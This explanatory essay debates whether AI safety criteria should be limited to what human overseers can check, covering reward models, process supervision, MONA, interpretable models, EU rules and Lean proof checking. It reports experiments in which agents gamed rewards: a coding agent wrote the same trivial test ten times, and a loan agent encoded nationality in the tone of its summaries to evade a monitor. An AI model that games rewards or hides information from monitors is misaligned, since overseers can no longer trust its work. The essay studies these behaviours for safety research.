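# Should AI safety criteria be limited to what human overseers can compute and check?

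## What it means for an overseer to compute or check a safety criterion

A safety criterion is the measure people use to train, approve or refuse an AI system's behaviour. It may be as simple as a cap on the computing power used to build the system, or as hard to interpret as a number produced by a neural network. The overseer is the person or group responsible for judging the system, such as a developer's safety team, a regulator, or a single engineer with an approval button. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. According to the paper, oversight works only if errors are detectable and the overseer is able to detect them.

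*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that oversight currently "bottoms out in human judgement" and warns that this judgement is fast becoming the weakest part of the process. Systems now produce long, complex outputs that people must judge under time pressure, and people begin to reward work for looking good rather than for its quality. In response, some researchers hold that a safety criterion must be something people can evaluate without relying on the system being judged, while others would trust criteria that only an AI can compute.

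### Training against a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat to introduce training. The thermostat earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and none otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, it makes the choices that earned points more often, and it ends up turning the heater on when the room is cold.

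Language models go through much the same loop. The trainer takes a prompt and samples several responses from the model. A scorer gives each response a number. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches. In symbols, the adjustment to the parameters θ is

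Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and πθ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that response. The gradient term, ∇θ log πθ(y | x), is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. Ψ measures how good y was, usually by comparing its score with the average for the same prompt. The update makes y more likely when Ψ is positive and less likely when Ψ is negative.

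The criterion enters this equation only through Ψ. If the scorer misses a danger in a response, Ψ is the same as it would be without the danger, so training does nothing to remove it.

A scorer can check an arithmetic answer against a known one, but most of what people want from an AI system has no known correct answer. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts picking out the tiles of an image that contain a traffic light, which a designer can describe precisely, with the many tasks whose nuances are hard to express mathematically. For those tasks, developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. If training optimizes the proxy hard enough, it can stop matching what they want.

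### Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

The best-known proxy is the reward model, a neural network that developers train on human preferences to score outputs. People are better at saying which of two responses they prefer than at marking one out of ten, so the training data consist of comparisons. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach others followed, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

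Developers usually start from an existing language model and attach a small final layer that outputs a single number, r. They then assume that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one response to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead to about 88 per cent. Fitting adjusts the network to give high probability to the choices the labellers made. The penalty for each pair is −log P(preferred response wins), which is about 0.13 if the network scores the preferred response two points higher than the other and about 2.13 if it scores it two points lower.

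The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A score of 5 means nothing by itself. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices give no basis for comparing scores across prompts. The data record which response labellers preferred, but both may have been dangerous. An overseer who wants to refuse everything below some level of safety must get the cut-off from another source.

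### Reading, computing and confirming

People use "checkable" to mean that they can read a criterion, compute its value in a given case, or confirm a value that someone else computed. A criterion often meets one of these conditions but not the others. For example, it is easy to confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, but finding those factors can be infeasible.

RSA numbers are products of two large primes, published as challenges to gauge the security of a common form of encryption. Anyone who understands multiplication can understand the criterion for success, which is to find two primes whose product is the number. But finding them for a 240-digit RSA number took about 1,000 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. Weis (2026) reports in *RSA-896* that he factored a 270-digit number on September 19, 2026, with the help of Claude, Anthropic's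 AI model. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, identifies Weis as an Anthropic researcher who ran the work on idle GPUs, the chips used for most AI training.

A laptop can confirm the factorization of RSA-896 in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two factors that Weis gives. A reader can partly check it by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. Only the full multiplication proves the result, but it doesn't require trusting Weis or Claude or knowing how they found the factors.

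A claim is checkable here if the overseer can confirm or reject it with the resources available, perhaps with untrusted help. Independent evaluation is stricter because the overseer must work out whether a criterion is met without trusting anything the system being judged says, even about where to look. The difference hardly matters in factoring, where a bad hint wastes only one multiplication. It matters a great deal in a review of a million lines of code, where a hint about where to look can lead the reviewer past the flaw.

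Factoring is also an unusually easy case, because someone who claims that a number has factors can present them for checking, just as someone who claims that a program has a bug can present the bug. There is often nothing similar to present for the claim that a program has no bugs, and many safety claims have this form.

### Five criteria compared

The table applies the same distinctions to five measures that an overseer might use.

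| Criterion | Who can read it | Who can compute its value | Who can confirm a reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute used | Anyone; it is roughly chips multiplied by hours | The developer, from its own logs | Someone with access to the logs or the data centre |
| Unit tests passed | Anyone who reads code | Anyone with the program and a computer | The same people, by running the tests again |
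| Rubric score from an AI judge | Anyone | The AI judge; a person could too, slowly | A person who re-marks the items, with expert knowledge for some |
| Reward model's score | Nobody; the weights do not show its reasons | Anyone who holds the weights | Anyone who holds the weights, but only as the network's output |
| AI's estimate of the probability of harm | Anyone can read the question; nobody can read how the AI reaches its answer | The AI | Nobody, for a single action; a long track record gives indirect evidence |

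Training compute looks like the easiest of the five to calculate, since it is a simple sum of GPU hours. Lambert reports that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, on top of 2.8 million for the base model. But someone who has only the finished model can estimate these figures but not confirm them, because the evidence is not in the model.

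*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that if two cases leave identical records but call for different verdicts, no monitor that reads only the record can get both right. Adding more monitors of the same record does not help. The paper's example is a bibliography, where an invented reference can look exactly like a real one and only a search of the literature can tell them apart.

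Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. They do well in every column, but code of little use can still pass them. Lambert gives a short function for computing Fibonacci numbers and three tests for it, on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The function passes all three and earns the full reward, but computing the hundredth Fibonacci number with it would take about 10²¹ calls, or some 36,000 years at a billion calls a second. Anyone can confirm that the tests passed, but they are only a proxy for whether the function is useful.

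A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge marks separately and combines into a score. One of Lambert's examples has ten items for grading a museum curator's proposal for an exhibition of obscure artifacts. A marker can count whether the response names exactly five artifacts, but needs some knowledge of archaeology to check that they come from different cultures and periods. Whether the choice was "thoughtful" depends on who is marking. In large-scale training the marker is normally another language model, and Lambert cites studies in which such judges were inconsistent and favoured their own responses over those of other models. A person can therefore read the whole rubric without knowing how the judge arrived at the score.

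Two auditors who run the same reward model weights on the same text will get the same score, apart from rounding differences. This lets them confirm the model's output, but not whether the response deserved that score.

An AI's estimate of the probability of harm is even harder to confirm, because a single outcome is almost no evidence of a probability. Suppose an AI puts the risk from each of a hundred similar, independent actions at one in a thousand, and no harm follows. The chance of that result is about 90 per cent if the estimate is right, and still about 37 per cent if the true risk is ten times higher. The overseer would need roughly 300 harmless actions before a risk of one in a hundred looked implausible. That many trials are feasible for a customer-service bot, but nobody can run them for an action that might cause a catastrophe.

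### Defined, computable and affordable

A criterion can be defined exactly even if no procedure can compute it. Li and colleagues give an example close to what overseers care about, which is whether a system will keep its goal forever. For any computer program, one can build a system that pursues its assigned goal while running the program in the background, and that switches to another goal if the program halts. This system keeps its goal forever exactly when the program never halts. A method that could always tell whether such systems keep their goals could therefore always tell whether a program halts, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can.

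This rules out any single method that works for every system. It may still be possible to prove that a particular system keeps its goal, or to check that a system keeps it over the next thousand steps.

Other quantities are computable in principle but require too much computation in practice. Trying one divisor after another would eventually factor any RSA number. But *New RSA number factored*, a post from September 2026, estimates that factoring a 2048-bit number, the size now recommended for encryption, would take roughly ten billion times the effort of factoring the 862-bit number that Eric Lu had just completed. The limit of what can be computed in practice depends on the available tools, and the 2026 factoring records moved it a little.

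Human attention is usually the scarce resource in overseeing AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action as impossible when AI agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends that people instead make decisions at set points, and that how often they do so depend on the risk.

Li and colleagues work out how far apart such points may lie. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then a run of L steps is wholly correct with probability at least p^L. To keep that guarantee at or above a target τ, the overseer can wait at most

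L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

steps between checks, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 95 per cent reliability per step and a target of 50 per cent, L* is 13. Raise the reliability to 99 per cent and it becomes 68. But an overseer who wants 90 per cent assurance from a system that is 95 per cent reliable per step has to look in after every two steps, which for an agent that takes thousands of steps is close to doing the work by hand. The formula also takes for granted that the overseer can recognise an error on seeing one.

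### Four positions

Under the strictest position, a criterion is acceptable only if people can evaluate it themselves, so that no safety judgment depends on trusting the system being judged. Advocates of formal verification would have people write a specification of what the system may and may not do, and would let an AI find the proof that the system complies, as long as a small trusted program can check that proof. Supporters of debate would have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, hoping that the judge can settle a dispute over an answer no person could have found. Under the most permissive position, overseers would trust criteria that only the system can compute, such as a learned reward or a predicted probability of harm, because the measures people can check may leave out too much of what makes an action dangerous.

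## The case for criteria that people can evaluate themselves

On the strictest view, people should evaluate an AI system without relying on that system at all. Supporters argue that a system computing its own measure can get both the measure and its behaviour wrong together, that people can correct only what they can see is wrong, and that whoever is accountable for a decision must be able to give reasons for it.

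### Why the judgement should come from outside

Harm gets past a check when the system does something harmful and the check misses it:

P(harm gets through) = P(harmful action) × P(check misses it, given that it is harmful)

Suppose one action in a hundred is harmful, and an outside reviewer misses a tenth of the harmful ones and blocks the rest. Then one action in a thousand does harm. If the system computes the check instead, the same mistake can affect both the action and the check. For example, if its training data wrongly list a chemical as harmless, it may recommend the chemical and also score the recommendation as safe. At worst, the check misses every harmful action, and the rate of harm goes back up to one in a hundred. A system that has learned to cheat can do as much harm without making any mistake.

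Companies that grade their own work have a similar problem. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found in Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind assumed that an AI under ordinary oversight would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The code could do this without stealth because it had access to the market and ordinary controls failed.

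Some gaps remain even if the system is honest and competent. Li and colleagues showed that no monitor can distinguish between two cases with identical records. They give the example of a coding agent that has to update a particular online service. The agent reaches the service through an alias, a name that another computer translates into an address. If the alias points to the wrong service and that service returns the same responses, the agent's log will be identical to the log of a correct update. Confirming which service was updated requires information from outside the log.

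But the information doesn't have to come from a person. An authenticated identity record would settle the case with nobody present, and Li and colleagues accept automating routine checks once designers have supplied such information. They reserve for people the authority to set and revise goals. The argument from independence is therefore a reason not to let a system judge itself, but it still allows a separate machine to be the judge.

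The argument depends on people because of its premise about correction. In reward hacking, a system scores well on a proxy through behaviour its designers did not want. Developers mostly deal with this by noticing the behaviour and changing the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, that this works only if someone can tell that the behaviour is bad, find a fix that leaves the system working, and replace the system before it does serious damage. If the criterion is a number that nobody can interpret, nobody can tell a deserved high score from an undeserved one, so nobody will know that the reward needs changing.

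Supporters also argue that if an institution has to answer for a system, somebody in it should know why the system acted as it did. Li and colleagues cite the Air Canada chatbot that told a passenger he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A loan officer can defend a refusal by pointing to the applicant's debts, and the applicant can dispute the figures, but neither can do much with an unexplained score of 0.31. This premise concerns what institutions owe to people, so it would stand even if the opaque score were more accurate.

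### Process supervision

Process supervision applies this position to training. The overseer rewards each step of the system's work for being sound, regardless of the outcome. Ought, a research organisation that wanted AI to support careful reasoning, gave an early statement of the safety case in its essay *The spectrum* (2022). *The spectrum* notes that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, without a record of earlier results, because they understood the plan for deploying it and were familiar with its modules. Ought hoped people could trust AI in the same way on tasks such as forecasting decades ahead, where results arrive too late to train on. It also argued that a system that isn't rewarded for outcomes has no incentive to game the measure of outcomes.

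The essay concedes that developers could "almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single metric. In computer vision and language processing, systems that engineers had divided into understandable parts performed worse than networks trained as a whole.

Step labels can catch errors that a check of the final answer misses. Suppose a problem asks for the numerator, x, of a fraction that equals 2/5 and has the denominator 3x − 7. The correct steps are 5x = 2(3x − 7), 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. If a model writes 5x = 6x + 14 as the second step and then drops the minus sign from x = −14, it still reaches the right answer. A grader who looks only at the answer gives full marks, while one who reads the steps rejects the second.

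In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps in school mathematics. They found that rewarding final answers took less labelling to get correct answers, but that reducing errors in the reasoning required feedback on the steps or something close to it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test at OpenAI. People labelled about 800,000 steps, in 75,000 solutions, as positive, negative or neutral. At half a minute a step, that would take one person nearly four working years. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the labels and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of about 0.90, but if one of them is at 0.1 instead,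 the score falls to about 0.09.

For each problem, the researchers generated many solutions and kept the one with the highest score. This method gave the right answer to 78.2 per cent of a sample from MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it reached 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained only on final answers.

That is good evidence that training on step labels makes a reward model better at picking correct solutions. It is weaker evidence for safety, because Lightman and colleagues did not use the reward model to train the system that wrote the solutions, so they did not test whether such training would teach it to write steps that only look sound. People could follow every step they labelled, but the resulting reward model is as hard to interpret as any other.

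Human labels are expensive, so developers have since moved away from them. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning with images, later methods label steps automatically. They continue a partial solution many times and rate its last step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A step that nobody understands gets a high rating if it tends to lead to the right answer, so these methods give up Ought's reason for supervising the process.

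### MONA

Even honest step labels don't stop a system from learning to plan around them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, an action earns credit for the rewards that come after it. At step i, training favours the action that maximises

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where each r is the reward for one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. An early step that disables a sensor can pay off many steps later. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, cuts the sum short and maximises

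rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is an approver's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps each look worthwhile to the approver. The agent gets no extra reward for setting up a later cheat, even if the approver doesn't know the cheat exists.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three environments. Wherever a language model was the agent, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. In the first environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model marked the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent responded to a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times. The test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, so the agent's function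 could pass by returning its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. MONA's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on tests neither agent had seen.

The second environment concerned loans. The agent summarised an application and decided from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In a blog post on the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the ordinary agent's score as near-perfect, and the monitor rarely penalised it. This agent had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It called a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio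 "very low" and warned that an English teacher with identical finances had "very little disposable income". The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its decisions.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it. The researchers suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. Whatever the cause, people could easily read the monitor's criterion, yet the agent satisfied it while doing what it was meant to prevent.

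The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the reward counts every box, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the original team's released data. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the rates were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

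The drop in MONA's performance on the loans, from nearly 1 to 0.4, is one the designers wanted. The more serious drawback is that MONA makes it harder to learn good plans that no approver foresees. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol (move 37 of their second game) that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. None of their environments contains a brilliant plan of this sort, so their experiments don't measure this loss. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes they considered limited enough to detect and repair.

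A MONA agent can still outperform its approver. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as the approver would alone if training works perfectly and the approver rates each action by how well the approver could do after it. For example, a chess player who judges positions well but overlooks moves could train a program this way to always play the move the player would rate highest.

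The method fails if the approver looks at results. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the approver's forecast with the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to encode nationality in the tone again, because the copy responded to it. A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders who spotted the code would correctly forecast a high reward, and their forecast would be treated as approval.

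No person approved anything in these experiments. A language model gave the approval in two of the environments, and in Camera Dropbox the researchers computed it from a policy that already solved the task properly. Heath tested approvers that learned from examples. The best run produced no reward hacking but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time, and an agent that rarely succeeds has few chances to cheat. The study was also a small pilot, mostly of single runs, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original. It is still unknown whether MONA works with the fallible approvers that people would use in practice.

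MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The overseer has to choose steps small enough to judge. Even then, the agent gains by making each step look good, which is more dangerous if [trained models learn to mislead the people who rate them].

### Interpretable models instead of explanations

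MONA changes what a neural network learns but leaves the network unreadable. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that people should not use unreadable models for high-stakes decisions when they can build readable ones. An explanation of an unreadable model is a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%, and the person relying on it can't tell which cases those are.

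Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant can check the prediction by hand and correct a wrong count of prior offences. Anyone can also see that the rules use age and sex, and object to that.

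Rudin expects such rules to exist because many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. This argument is most convincing for tables of meaningful facts, such as age and prior offences. It is much weaker for language models, because nobody has found a rule list that can write software or hold a conversation.

Later experiments on how people use readable models complicated the case further. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see inside a simple model predicted its output better but were worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Readability lets an overseer find an error, but many overseers will still miss it. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko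 and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), found that people in two policy settings could understand black-box models about as well as supposedly interpretable ones.

### A threshold and a duty in EU law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, that comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. An inspector can confirm this from the developer's logs without knowing anything about what the model does. But the criterion is flawed because it ignores what the model does. Two models of equal size may differ greatly in the information they can give about making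 weapons, and better training methods achieve the same ability with less computing. The Act makes the rule less rigid by letting developers contest the presumption and letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold. These provisions have applied since August 2025.

Article 14 is central to this question and far harder to verify. It requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but it is harder to confirm that the overseer would know when to press it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing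 harm but lack the means to do so.

The duty has not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

### Slow reviewers, automation bias and surprising plans

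Human evaluation is slow. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety argument took about four person-months and covered only one document about one model. Supporters reply that people need not judge every action as it happens. Farquhar and colleagues would allow an approver to commission a whole research project on one proposed step, since training, unlike a running system, can wait for the answer. But training also involves far more steps than anyone could research. In practice, a learned model has to imitate the human approver, so the overseer must again trust a reward model, though one that scores smaller and more familiar things.

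Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output, is a more serious problem for the position. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI alone outperformed the person, adding the person tended to make decisions worse. A supporter can answer that people are less likely to defer to the machine if they form their own view before seeing its output, so the finding supports stricter rules on independent judgement. Judging independently takes still more time, however, and requires skill, which automation erodes by taking away the routine cases people practise on and leaving them the hardest ones.

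Limiting criteria to what overseers can check can mean refusing good plans that nobody foresaw. When the measure of success is beyond doubt, as in Go, refusing them is a waste. When the measure is in doubt, a strange plan with a high score may be brilliant or may be exploiting a fault in the measure, and the overseer can't tell which. Whether to refuse such plans then depends on the stakes. If a good plan gains 1 and a bad one loses 100, refusing every incomprehensible plan is correct as long as more than one in 101 is bad. If a bad plan loses no more than a good one gains, refusal makes sense only when most of them are bad. The case for refusing such plans is therefore much stronger for releasing a new organism than for testing code on an isolated computer.

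An agent might also explain a surprising plan before the approver rates it. This would keep some good plans from being rejected, provided that people can check reasoning they could not have produced, which is disputed. Farquhar and colleagues permit such explanations but warn that they can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because a persuasive explanation can win approval for a bad plan.

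## The case for written specifications with machine-checked proofs

An overseer who approves only plans that people can understand will reject good plans that are too long or strange to follow. Advocates of formal verification think people can avoid much of that loss by reading the specification instead of the plan. The plan comes with a proof that it meets the specification, and a trusted program checks the proof. A faulty proof should fail the check no matter who wrote it, so the method doesn't require the AI to be honest or people to understand its plan.

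Dalrymple (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems*, expects the most important plans to be too complex for any team of people to check. He hopes a team can check the specification and its vocabulary instead, since scientific principles and requirements are usually far simpler than engineering blueprints. For example, the rule that an airliner's wing must survive one and a half times the greatest load expected in service fits in a sentence, unlike the drawings of the wing.

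In 2024 Dalrymple and others named this approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which anyone can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. Dalrymple accepts that nobody can rule out a catastrophe caused by an unlucky coincidence, so he asks for a proven upper limit on its probability.

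### A certificate for a simple controller

Take an incubator that keeps cell cultures warm. Let x be the number of degrees it is above its target, and y the extra degrees its heating plate will add over the next minute. Each minute the incubator loses half its excess warmth and gains y, while the controller halves y. Writing x′ and y′ for the values a minute later,

x′ = x/2 + y

y′ = y/2

These equations, which include the controller, are the world model. The specification is that an incubator starting at its target temperature, with y = 2, always stays less than five degrees from the target.

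A simulation gives excesses of 0, 2, 2, 1.5 and 1 degrees over the first four minutes. That looks fine, but it covers one starting point and four minutes. To cover every later minute, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that depends on the system's current state and never rises as the system runs. The obvious candidate, x² + y², fails at once, because it goes from 4 to 5 in the first minute. But V = x² + 4y² works. In the simulation it falls from 16 to 8, then to 5 and 2.5, and the following identity proves that it never rises from any state:

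V − V′ = ¼x² + (3/2)y² + ½(x − y)²

The left side is how much V falls in a minute. The right side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. To check the identity, a program puts x/2 + y and y/2 into the formula for V, multiplies out, and confirms that both sides equal ¾x² − xy + 2y². Since V starts at 16 and never rises, x² never exceeds 16, so the incubator stays within four degrees of its target.

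The simulated excess never passes two degrees, so this certificate is looser than it could be. If the limit had been three degrees, the certificate would have failed to prove that the controller complied, even though it did. An overseer who insists on proof will therefore sometimes reject a safe system.

Trial and error is enough to find the 4 in this function, since any number from 16/9 up to just under 6.25 would work. With a smaller number, V rises from some states. With a larger one, V still never rises, but it starts too high to rule out an excess of five degrees. But trial and error won't find a certificate for a power grid run by a neural network. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes that AI do the searching, by training neural networks to serve as certificates, "while the checker stays small and trusted". A wrong guess would then simply fail the check. Similar certificates exist for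 random systems, where the quantity must never rise on average. If it is never negative, starts at 1, and is at least 1,000 in every harmful state, the chance of ever reaching a harmful state is at most one in a thousand.

### ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into the approach, according to its web page *Safeguarded AI*. Under the 2024 plan, which Dalrymple directed, ARIA would show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, for example in energy networks and clinical trials. A gatekeeper would let an AI's output through only if it came with a proof. A successful demonstration was meant to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. ARIA earmarked £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, and offered to pay up to five teams to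 work on proposals for three and a half months.

ARIA cancelled that competition in November 2025, before choosing a winner. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the skills the money was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. As a new demonstration, he proposed a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections have moved from dedicated wires to the internet.

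The American defence programme HACMS is a precedent. Its engineers ran formally verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the software held up under sustained attack by testers.

Dalrymple also expected proof to be a better training signal than tests. The sorting function in the MONA experiments returned its input unchanged. Nobody could prove that it always gives an ordered list, because a proof has to cover every list. But a function that always returns an empty list would meet a specification that only requires the output to be ordered, so somebody has to remember to add that the output must contain the same items as the input.

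By May 2026 Ammann had become programme director and published a new thesis, which redirected the £18 million to open-source software that AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann now considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and shifted the focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA therefore kept the technique but gave up, at least for now, on the policy it was meant to support. A verified firewall protects a water system from attack by people or AI, but it doesn't limit what a powerful AI may do elsewhere.

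According to the thesis, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them as proof search grows, so Ammann wants people to audit those carefully. Part of the tooling money goes to software that would show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Another part pays for research on how groups who disagree about acceptable risk could settle on a specification.

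### Can people trust the checker?

Mathematics should be the easiest place to try this division of labour, because a theorem about numbers needs no model of the physical world. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems and wrote the proofs in Lean, a language for stating and proving theorems. A small program called Lean's kernel accepts or rejects each proof.

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture published by Ramana Kumar. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel skipped a check on one unusual kind of definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction and, from that, anything at all. Lean's developers,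 led by de Moura, had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the fault. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug.

Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The record of independent checkers is therefore better than Paulson thought, though the Collatz proof shows that two of them can fail together.

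By October, Lean came with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Con-leche checks all of Lean's mathematics library in about 100 seconds. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Con-leche's guarantee still assumes that set theory is consistent and that the compiler works, but these assumptions are the same for every proof, so people can keep testing them. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

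Checking a proof is easier than finding one, but it can still take a lot of computing power. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes trying to check Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines. His computer quickly ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Does the formal statement match what people meant?

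Even a perfect kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no cube of a positive whole number is the sum of two such cubes, and likewise for higher powers. The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet the code looks right and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

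People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI proved in Lean that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof still went to a committee of five outside experts. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones.

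Three weeks later Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. It took specialists to notice the weakness, and safety specifications will often cover matters on which nobody has comparable expertise.

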